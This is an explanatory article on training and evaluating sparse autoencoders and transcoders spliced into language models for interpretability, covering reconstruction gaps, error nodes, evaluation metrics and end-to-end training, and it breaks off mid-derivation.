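# Training methods that reduce the loss caused by splicing sparse dictionaries into language models

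## Why inserting a sparse dictionary makes a model's predictions worse

A sparse dictionary is a tool for studying the internals of a neural network, usually a large language model. At any point in its computation, the model's state is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people can rarely interpret those numbers individually. The dictionary rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction represents a concept people can name, such as a city or a plural subject. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal parts, use these directions to trace how the model arrived at an answer.

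A sparse dictionary never reconstructs a model's activation vector exactly. When researchers put the reconstructed vector back into the model, its predictions get worse, so the dictionary describes a somewhat worse model than the one they set out to study. Several training methods reduce this loss, but they differ in how much compute they need and how readable they leave the dictionary's directions.

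### The residual stream, MLP layers and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, gives a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure of its mistakes is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text.

For each token the model carries a vector of activations from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the output of an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Leaving out normalization, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

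$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}.$$

Inside the MLP layer, one matrix maps the input to a set of neurons, a simple nonlinear function is applied to each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back. Each layer adds its output to the same stream, so an error introduced at a middle layer reaches every layer above it.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point to superposition as the reason a model's neurons are hard to interpret directly. The model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) studies this in a toy model that goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2022). A matrix $W$ maps a vector $x$ of $n$ features into $d$ dimensions, and its transpose maps the result back to give the output $\phi(W^{T}Wx)$,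 where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. When $n$ is larger than $d$, the columns of $W$ can't all be at right angles to each other, so every feature leaks a little into others. As long as few features are active at once, the leaks stay small and $\phi$ can remove most of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse dictionary tries to undo the squeeze. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds an activation from that same activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into one number per latent (a latent is one unit of the dictionary), and a decoder turns those numbers back into an activation:

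$$p = W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is the direction that a latent reads, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it writes. There are far more latents than dimensions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gave their SAEs 46,080 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, an old and cheap model on which much of this research runs. Training minimizes

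$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(z),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Since the loss compares the activation with its own reconstruction and never involves the rest of the model, this is local training.

Without a limit on the number of active latents the dictionary could simply copy its input. Four ways of setting that limit are common, and they differ in $\sigma$ and $S$:

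- ReLU with an L1 penalty: $z_i = \max(0, p_i)$ and $S = \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The penalty falls on the size of the active latents as well as on their number, so reconstructions come out too short, a fault that researchers call shrinkage.
- TopK: keep the $k$ largest entries of $p$ and set the rest to zero, with $S = 0$. The average number of active latents per token, L0, is then $k$ by construction.
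- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024): over a batch of $B$ tokens, keep the $Bk$ largest entries of the whole batch, again with $S = 0$. L0 still averages $k$, but a difficult token can have more active latents than an easy one.
- JumpReLU: $z_i = p_i$ if $p_i > \theta_i$ and zero otherwise, with a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent and $S = \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, a plain count of the active latents. A count has no useful gradient, so training has to approximate one.

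The newer variants reduce shrinkage but don't eliminate it. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were still about 10% shorter than the activations.

### Splicing, the gap and error nodes

Splicing means running the language model under study (the host model) up to the point where the dictionary goes, replacing the activations there with the dictionary's reconstruction, and running the remaining layers on the result. The functional reconstruction gap is how much this worsens the model's predictions, usually measured as the rise in cross-entropy loss. Researchers also use KL divergence, which measures how far the spliced model's next-token distribution is from the original model's.

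One of Braun and colleagues' locally trained SAEs sits in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, before the attention block of layer 6. It has an L0 of 69.4, and splicing it in raises the model's loss by 0.145, from 3.139. The spliced model therefore assigns about 13% less probability to the correct next token than the original does, as a geometric average. Errors can compound when dictionaries are spliced into several layers at once.

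There is a way to get the original output back exactly, which is to put the error back in. Goodfire, an interpretability company that replicated part of the *Circuit Tracing* work, distinguishes the two set-ups. A full replacement model substitutes the dictionary's reconstructions for all the MLP outputs. A local replacement model corrects each reconstruction $\hat{y}$ by its error,

$$e = y - \hat{y},$$

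which restores the original MLP output $y$. The errors come from one particular prompt, so the corrected model only holds for that prompt.

From the local replacement model Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, a map of the linear effects that tokens, latents and leftover errors have on each other and on the output for one prompt. The input $h_t$ to latent $t$, before its activation function, is the sum of the edges that lead into it:

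$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection. The leftover $e$ at each layer and token becomes an error node. It has edges going out, like any other node, but none coming in, since no latent produced it, and there is nothing in it to read. A researcher who traces an effect backwards and lands on an error node has to stop there.

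Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't see where the latents connected with refusal came from. A dictionary is likely to do badly on prompts like this, which are unlike ordinary text, but these are also the prompts on which a safety researcher would most want it to work. Adding the error back therefore only moves the damage out of the loss and into the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

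### Why squared error is the wrong target

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still make the model's predictions much worse. Suppose an activation has two independent directions, $u$ and $v$, both symmetric around zero, with variances 9 and 1. The layers above use only $v$. They predict token A with near certainty when $v$ is positive and token B when it is negative, and these predictions are correct. At $v = 0$, they give each token a probability of one half.

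Now allow the dictionary to keep only one direction. It replaces the other with its mean, zero.

| The dictionary keeps | Squared error | Fraction of variance unexplained | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (variance 9) | 1 | 0.10 | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ |
| $v$ (variance 1) | 9 | 0.90 | about 0 |

If the kept direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $u$, the squared error is $1 + 8\sin^2\theta$. This is smallest at $\theta = 0$, so local training keeps $u$ rather than $v$ or a compromise between them. The resulting dictionary explains 90% of the variance, but splicing it in leaves the model's predictions no better than a coin toss. Training on the model's output instead keeps $v$ and loses nothing in prediction, but it drops $u$, so the reconstruction is very poor by the usual measure. That dictionary would mislead anyone who wanted to know everything the activation contains.

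Minimizing squared error favors $u$ whenever its variance is larger, even if the ratio is far below 9 to 1. A higher ratio only improves the bad dictionary's score. At 99 to 1, it would explain 99% of the variance and harm the output exactly as much.

The example depends on scarcity, since a dictionary with room for both directions could keep both under either objective. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that if real activations used a small, finite set of true features, an SAE would find all of them, and training on squared error would do no harm. They worry about feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one latent into several narrower ones that each cover a smaller slice of the data. Some of the dictionary's capacity can then go to distinctions the model doesn't use. They also report a direction in GPT-2 small that has little effect on the output. The locally trained SAE represents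 it faithfully, while an SAE trained on the output and on later layers does not. One direction is weak evidence, and how much of a typical activation is like $u$ remains an empirical question.

Real language models do have lopsided variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers of ten language models. This direction comes from massive activations, which are huge values at a few tokens and dimensions that the model uses to steer attention. The model needs this direction, unlike $u$, but its size lets a dictionary explain most of the total variance while reconstructing everything else poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

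The big direction also uses up the sparsity budget. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least partly along it. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. With 64 active latents as before, the error in the rest of the activation fell by 0.8% to 33.9% depending on the model, and the damage from splicing fell by up to 44%. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs don't have this problem, since excluding the big direction from the calculation hardly changes their unexplained fraction.

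### Are the errors worse than random?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and found that this changed the next-token probabilities far more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. He called the errors pathological. The result puzzled people because it suggested that SAEs were somehow wrong in just the directions that hurt predictions. If squared error ignores what the model uses, one might expect the errors to affect later layers like random noise.

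Later papers mostly attribute Gurnee's result to the noise used for comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and barely in others, but Gurnee's noise was spread equally over all directions, so much of it was probably in directions the model isn't sensitive to. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used more realistic perturbations, moving the original activation towards another one. But this also subtracts the original, which has a large effect by itself. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, fixed this by moving the original along the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

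Lee and Heimersheim ran the comparison on about 2 million tokens of web text. They reproduced Gurnee's result when they used noise spread equally in all directions as the baseline. With the new baselines, the KL divergence from SAE reconstructions was generally about what one would expect for an error of that size. The SAE and baseline values were nearly the same at layer 6, but results varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't settle why. Engels and colleagues summarize the follow-ups by saying that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

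The claim that SAE errors are especially harmful has not held up well. But the error from splicing in a dictionary still does roughly as much harm as a realistic change of the same length to the activation, and much more than featureless noise of that length.

Reconstructions may also lack structure that their distance from the original doesn't measure. Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that real activations sit on plateaus, regions in which small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested whether artificial activations made from SAE latents behave the same way. Matching the statistics and geometry of the latents made the artificial activations more like real ones, but they still lacked plateaus, which suggests that a real activation is more than a collection of latents that are active together.

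### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues tested whether the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can be predicted from the activation itself. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with public SAEs for each. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 stretches of text, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest.

Across SAEs, a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. A linear function explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, and less for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents. The regression does more than correct shrinkage by stretching the reconstruction, because that would give the predicted error a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, and the actual figure was about 0.5.

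The nonlinear part of the error, which no linear map of the activation could predict, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs got wider at the same L0, while the linear part shrank. At other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, but there are too few public SAEs at those layers to be sure. When Engels and colleagues trained fresh SAEs on the two parts, the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were around 5 percentage points less interpretable. The differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary would eventually learn.

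Both parts of the error increase the model's loss. In Gemma 2 9B, adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered cross-entropy loss roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part stays flat as a locally trained SAE widens at a fixed L0, so if this trend holds, widening the SAE will never eliminate the added loss. Choosing the active latents more carefully doesn't solve this either, since a search procedure that optimized them for each token cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

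The linear part looks easier to deal with. Engels and colleagues suggest giving the dictionary a small dense channel beside its latents. Delisle and Tan treat the dominant direction separately, which is a one-dimensional case of this. But whatever passes through such a channel bypasses the sparse latents, which are the part a person can read.

### Four things to change

A bigger dictionary of the same kind is thus an unpromising way to close the gap. That leaves four things to change.

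The most direct fix is to change the training loss. End-to-end training compares the spliced model's output with the original model's output, instead of measuring squared error at the point where the dictionary is inserted, so in the two-direction example the dictionary would keep $v$.

One can also change what the dictionary predicts. An SAE describes an activation but leaves the computation between activations unchanged. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that this is awkward at MLP layers because a typical latent combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder instead predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, so it replaces the whole layer, with or without an affine path around the latents.

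Dictionaries also differ in how many layers each latent writes to. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Finally, most of this work keeps the host model frozen. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead trained the model's parameters together with a codebook, which is closely related to a sparse dictionary. Fine-tuning the host model lets it adapt to the dictionary's errors, but the resulting model differs somewhat from the original.

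## How to measure the gap and the interpretability of the result

Comparing these four changes requires measuring both how much splicing harms the model's predictions and how well people can understand the latents. A dictionary can do well on one and badly on the other. The choice of scale also matters a great deal, since one SAE for GPT-4 scored 98% on one scale and 10% on another.

### Reconstruction error

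The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary with the laziest possible predictor, one that always outputs the mean:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $y$ is whatever the dictionary has to predict, $\hat{y}$ is its prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of $y$. A value of 0 means the prediction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean. Some papers call this quantity normalized mean squared error.

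As the two-direction example showed, FVU doesn't measure whether the missing part matters to the model. Averaging FVU over layers also hides how much it varies between them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. With ten active latents in every layer, FVU averaged 27.64% over the model's 36 layers, but it was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer.

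Squared error is still a decent guide to the damage to predictions within one family of dictionaries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found a clean power-law relationship between the two when they varied only the size of the SAE. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs did less damage than SAEs with other activation functions, so it's risky to compare different designs by squared error.

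### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The rise in cross-entropy is $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, the spliced model's loss minus the original's. For KL divergence, researchers average the following over tokens, with $p$ for the original model's next-token distribution and $q$ for the spliced model's:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The increase in cross-entropy and the KL divergence would agree on average if the text followed the original model's probabilities. On real text they can differ. In an invented example, there are only two possible next tokens. At one position the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, and splicing lowers it to 0.4. At another position, splicing raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. The changes cancel, so the average cross-entropy doesn't rise, but the KL divergences at the two positions are 0.33 and 0.38.

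KL divergence is better than cross-entropy loss for checking that the spliced model behaves like the original, including its mistakes. But both measures are averages over a lot of text, so serious damage on a few unusual prompts barely affects them. Neither shows whether the spliced model computes its output by the same steps as the original.

### Loss recovered and compute recovered

It's hard to know whether a rise of 0.2 in cross-entropy is a lot, so researchers put it on a scale. The usual one is loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

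$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_0$ is the loss after zero-ablation, that is, after replacing the activation with zeros. A harmless dictionary scores 100%, and one that is as bad as zeros scores 0%.

The weak point of this score is its baseline. Zeroing the residual stream discards nearly everything the model has computed up to that layer, so $H_0$ is very high and even a poor dictionary scores well. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents, spliced into one layer of GPT-4, scored 98.2%. They considered this kind of score misleading and instead estimated the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one, which was about 10% of GPT-4's.

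Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call this pretraining compute recovered and read it off the host model's own training curve. If $L(C)$ is the host's loss after compute $C$, and $C_{\text{total}}$ is all the compute spent on pretraining it, then

$$\text{compute recovered} = \frac{L^{-1}(H^*)}{C_{\text{total}}}.$$

The method decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, but the measure works the same way. The host was a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71. At a loss of 2.72, the decomposed model recovered 82.4% of the training compute. At 2.84 it recovered 26.9%, and at 3.02 only 8.0%. Loss falls slowly late in training, so the first 0.01 of added loss is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the compute.

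Suppose splicing a dictionary into this model raises its loss to 2.94. On the same curve, Bushnaq and colleagues measured 11.8% of compute recovered at that loss, and the figure doesn't depend on what caused the loss. The two zero-ablation losses below are illustrative. A loss of 11 is about what a model gets by guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, and a loss of 4 represents a milder ablation, such as zeroing the output of one MLP layer.

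| Measure of the same splice | Value |
|---|---|
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.23 |
| Loss recovered, if $H_0 = 11$ | 97.2% |
| Loss recovered, if $H_0 = 4$ | 82.2% |
| Pretraining compute recovered | 11.8% |

Few people can use compute recovered, because it requires the host's training curve. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published value, the one for GPT-4. They also point out that comparing values between host models assumes that both were trained about equally efficiently. A model trained far past the efficient point has a flatter curve, so the same rise in loss corresponds to a larger share of its training compute. Gao and colleagues' wording would also allow comparison with a smaller model trained from scratch, which might reach the same loss with less compute and so give a lower percentage.

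The simplest remedy is to publish $H_{\text{orig}}$, $H^*$ and $H_0$ themselves, so that readers can work out whichever ratio they trust.

### Replacement and completeness scores

For dictionaries used mainly to produce attribution graphs, it matters how much of the influence on the output runs through latents and how much comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, and Zhuo and colleagues give the formulas.

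Let $A_{v,u}$ be the direct effect of node $u$ on node $v$. Take absolute values and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}, \qquad B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and $B_{v,u}$ adds up the strengths of all paths from $u$ to $v$. Let $t$ be the node for the predicted token. Every path traced back from $t$ ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, so their influences on $t$ sum to 1. The replacement score is the share that belongs to the set $E$ of prompt tokens:

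$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}.$$

For completeness, let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The score averages $f_v$ over the latents and $t$, weighting each node by its influence on $t$, with $B_{t,t}$ set to 1:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

Here is an invented graph with five nodes: a prompt token $e$, latents $a$ and $b$, an error node $r$ and the output $t$.

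| Node | Direct effects on it | After scaling | $f_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 from $e$ | 1 from $e$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 3 from $a$, −2 from $r$ | 0.6 from $a$, 0.4 from $r$ | 0.6 |
| $t$ | 1 from $a$, 3 from $b$, 1 from $r$ | 0.2 from $a$, 0.6 from $b$, 0.2 from $r$ | 0.8 |

Working backwards from $t$:

$$B_{t,b} = 0.6, \qquad B_{t,a} = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.56,$$

$$B_{t,e} = 0.56 \times 1 = 0.56, \qquad B_{t,r} = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.44.$$

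The replacement score is 0.56. The completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.56 \times 1}{1 + 0.6 + 0.56} = \frac{1.72}{2.16} \approx 0.80.$$

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit at every node, while a path only counts towards replacement if it reaches the prompt without passing through an error node. If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but replacement falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven. Long paths may partly explain why, on one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, per-layer transcoders nearly matched a cross-layer transcoder on completeness (0.78 against 0.80) but scored much lower on replacement (0.37 against 0.61).

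A high score on either doesn't mean the graph explains everything. The scores use absolute values, so two large effects that cancel each other both count as influence. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, and the scores don't penalize this omission. If researchers prune a graph to make it readable, the nodes they remove count as errors, so scores for pruned and unpruned graphs aren't comparable.

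### Whether people can understand the latents

The most common test of interpretability is automated explanation scoring. A language model writes a short description of a latent from example texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. In SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, the new set mixes activating texts with random ones.

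Descriptions that are too broad can score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave the description "stop" a high score, although it covers many cases where the latent is inactive. Testing on random texts doesn't fix this, because few of them would contain "stop" at all. Gao and colleagues say that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, which makes it harder to show that a bigger dictionary is more interpretable.

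Intruder detection doesn't require a description of the latent. A language model receives several texts that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A high score means that the activating texts have something recognizable in common, though not necessarily something anyone can describe exactly. Neither test checks whether the latent affects the model's output.

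The other SAEBench tasks test for specific concepts among the latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits most of them, running each task five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. It calculates that two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be significant at 95% confidence, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five runs.

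| Task | What it involves | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Classify texts, for instance by language, using only the $k$ most relevant latents | 0.035 at $k=1$; 0.012 at $k=5$ |
| sae-probes | The same idea with 113 datasets instead of 5 and better-tuned classifiers | 0.004 at $k=1$; 0.008 at $k=5$ |
| RAVEL | Edit latents to make the model put Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language | 0.004 for the overall score |
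| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero the $N$ latents behind an unwanted cue, such as gender, and see if a biased classifier of professions improves | 0.031 at $N=10$; 0.086 at $N=500$ |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero $N$ latents tied to one class and see if only that class's classifier suffers | 0.083 at $N=50$; 0.039 at $N=500$ |
| Feature absorption | Look for gaps, such as a "starts with S" latent that misses some S words | Not audited |
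| Unlearning | Suppress latents tied to biology texts and see if the model loses only that knowledge | Not audited |

By the same standard, automated explanation scores need to differ by 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. The average TPP score at $N=50$ was only 0.094, so a single comparison is mostly noise.

SCR and TPP have a worse problem than noise. Chanin found that their scores at $N=500$ fell during SAE training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR at large $N$ was negatively correlated with how well an SAE had recovered them. He concludes that researchers shouldn't use either task to judge SAEs. The best metric was sae-probes, but even it did not reliably separate similar SAEs. On four variants of one architecture, each trained from three seeds, only seven of 34 metrics detected a difference between variants that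 was clearly more than chance. Four of the seven were plain reconstruction measures, and the others were RAVEL's overall score and two versions of sae-probes. On several of the remaining metrics, the best variant was different for each seed.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained end to end reached cross-entropy similar to that of other SAEs but did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Chanin rejects two of those four tasks, so the results on them are weaker evidence. The RAVEL result is harder to dismiss, and it's a good reason not to treat low loss as a sign of interpretable latents.

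### Similarity across random seeds

If a dictionary finds real parts of the model, training it again from a different random start should find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues check this by taking each of the $n$ latents in one dictionary, finding the closest direction $d'_j$ in the other, and averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, \cos(d_i, d'_j).$$

Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 with local training and 0.44 with end-to-end training. Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and 0.35, respectively. End-to-end training therefore seems to constrain the choice of latents much less, which is a concern for anyone who wants to interpret individual latents.

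But training can consistently find the wrong latents. In the two-direction example, local training picks $u$ every time, so it would score a perfect 1 even though its latent has no effect on predictions. Low similarity doesn't necessarily mean the latents are wrong either, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues say they're uncertain how much emphasis to put on the measure. The formula is also weak because several latents can share one match, and a larger dictionary offers more chances of a close match.

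### Making a fair comparison

Most of the measures above improve if the dictionary uses more latents, so a comparison has to hold L0 equal. Of the four cross-layer transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared, one with JumpReLU had the worst FVU, 32.17%, but the second-best replacement score. It had 452 active latents per token instead of the standard 360, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to the extra paths that these additional latents created in the graph.

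L0 can also change after training. One version of BatchTopK kept 360 latents per token during training but only 289 at inference, where it has to rely on fixed thresholds. Its FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. It's best to measure L0 on the same run that produces the other scores.

The dictionaries being compared also need to be the same size, since a larger one can reach a lower error with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from the result. Even dictionaries of the same nominal size can differ in how many latents still activate. Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU dictionary had as many latents as the others in the comparison, but 41.2% of its latents were dead (they had stopped activating),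 against about 3% for the TopK versions.

Dictionaries being compared should sit at the same place in the model. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs the accumulated output of every earlier layer, while a transcoder predicts only one MLP layer's contribution, so neither their FVUs nor their losses are directly comparable. When dictionaries replace several layers at once, the comparison also depends on whether each one receives the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier dictionaries.

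Methods need to be evaluated on the same tokens to be comparable, but papers filter their data differently. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens whose activation vectors are more than 20 times the average length, almost all of which are the first token of a sequence. Such tokens can inflate an SAE's explained variance. For graph scores, they keep only prompts on which the host model predicts the right token and the answer isn't too easy, so other prompts would give different scores.

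Finally, one dictionary per method isn't enough. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several, with L0 from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many of their evaluations correlate strongly with sparsity, so a single pair of dictionaries can't show whether a method is better or was tested at an L0 that happened to favor it. There's also no obviously right L0 to pick: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural number of latents.

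### Why L0 means different things for PLTs and CLTs

Equal L0 isn't enough for a fair comparison between a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). A PLT latent has one encoder direction and one decoder direction, but a CLT latent needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues therefore estimate that, with the same number of latents, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as the PLTs, where L is the number of layers in the model. In an 18-layer model, that means roughly nine times as many.

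Bushnaq and colleagues deal with this by counting sparsity in three ways. Here is what the counts give for a four-layer model with 16 active latents in each layer, an illustrative case:

| What one counts, per token | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per layer | 16 | 16 |
| Latents that contribute to an MLP output, averaged over layers | 16 | 40 |
| Directions in use, reading and writing | 128 | 224 |

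The average is 40 latents per MLP output because the first output draws on 16 latents, the second on 32, the third on 48 and the last on 64. Since each output in a CLT also draws on latents from earlier layers, L0 at a single layer isn't very informative. When Zhuo and colleagues let their CLT distribute its latents freely across layers, the last layer had an average of only 0.9 active latents of its own, because earlier latents were also writing to it.

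The raw count is sometimes fair to PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt about capitals on which the PLT graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, while the CLT needs only latents in layer 1. The CLT graph therefore gives a person less to read. Counting active latents makes sense when comparing how much there is to read, but anyone claiming that one dictionary describes the model more compactly should count the directions too.

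## Training a sparse autoencoder on the model's output

Local training compares an activation with its reconstruction but doesn't measure how the reconstruction affects later layers. Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs on the output those layers compute from the reconstruction. They changed only the training loss and kept the host model and the SAE's architecture the same, so their experiments on GPT-2 small are a fairly clean test of how much the choice of loss matters.

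### One training step

Suppose the SAE sits in the residual stream at layer $\ell$. For each batch of text, end-to-end training has five steps:

1. Run the original model, and keep the activation $x^{\ell}$ and the output distribution $y$ over next tokens.
2. Encode $x^{\ell}$ into latents $z$, and decode them into the reconstruction $\hat{x}^{\ell}$.
3. Run the remaining layers on $\hat{x}^{\ell}$. This gives new later activations $\hat{x}^{\ell+1}, \hat{x}^{\ell+2}, \dots$ and a new output distribution $\hat{y}$.
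4. Compute the KL divergence between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, and add a sparsity penalty.
5. Backpropagate from the output, down through the later layers and into the SAE. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the SAE changes.

The backward pass is the main difference from local training. Write $\delta = \hat{x}^{\ell} - x^{\ell}$ for the reconstruction error. Squared error is $\delta^{T}\delta$, so errors of the same length count the same in every direction. For a small error, the KL divergence is approximately

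$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} F\,\delta, \qquad F = J^{T}\left(\mathrm{diag}(y) - y\,y^{T}\right)J,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) with respect to the activation. $F$ is large in directions to which the output is sensitive and zero in directions that the later layers ignore. In the two-direction example, $F$ is zero along $u$, so dropping $u$ costs nothing.

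### The three losses

Braun and colleagues compared three losses, all with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{k} - x^{k} \rVert^2$$

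Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\phi$ is a sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the width of the residual stream. The second loss gives a pure end-to-end SAE. The third adds squared error at the layers after the SAE, weighted by $\beta$ ("ds" is short for downstream). It has no squared error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can still drop whatever later layers don't use.

Braun and colleagues halved the KL term in the third loss and set $\beta$ to 2.5 for SAEs at layers 2 and 6, but to 0.05 at layer 10. They found these coefficients hard to tune and tried few alternatives, so better settings probably exist.

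### Why the target is the original model's output

A more obvious output loss would be cross-entropy on the text itself. The trouble is that this rewards the SAE for making the model better. Let $t$ be the vector with a 1 at the token that actually came next and 0 elsewhere. The gradients with respect to the spliced model's logits are

$$\text{cross-entropy on the text: } \hat{y} - t, \qquad D_{KL}(y \,\Vert\, \hat{y}): \; \hat{y} - y.$$

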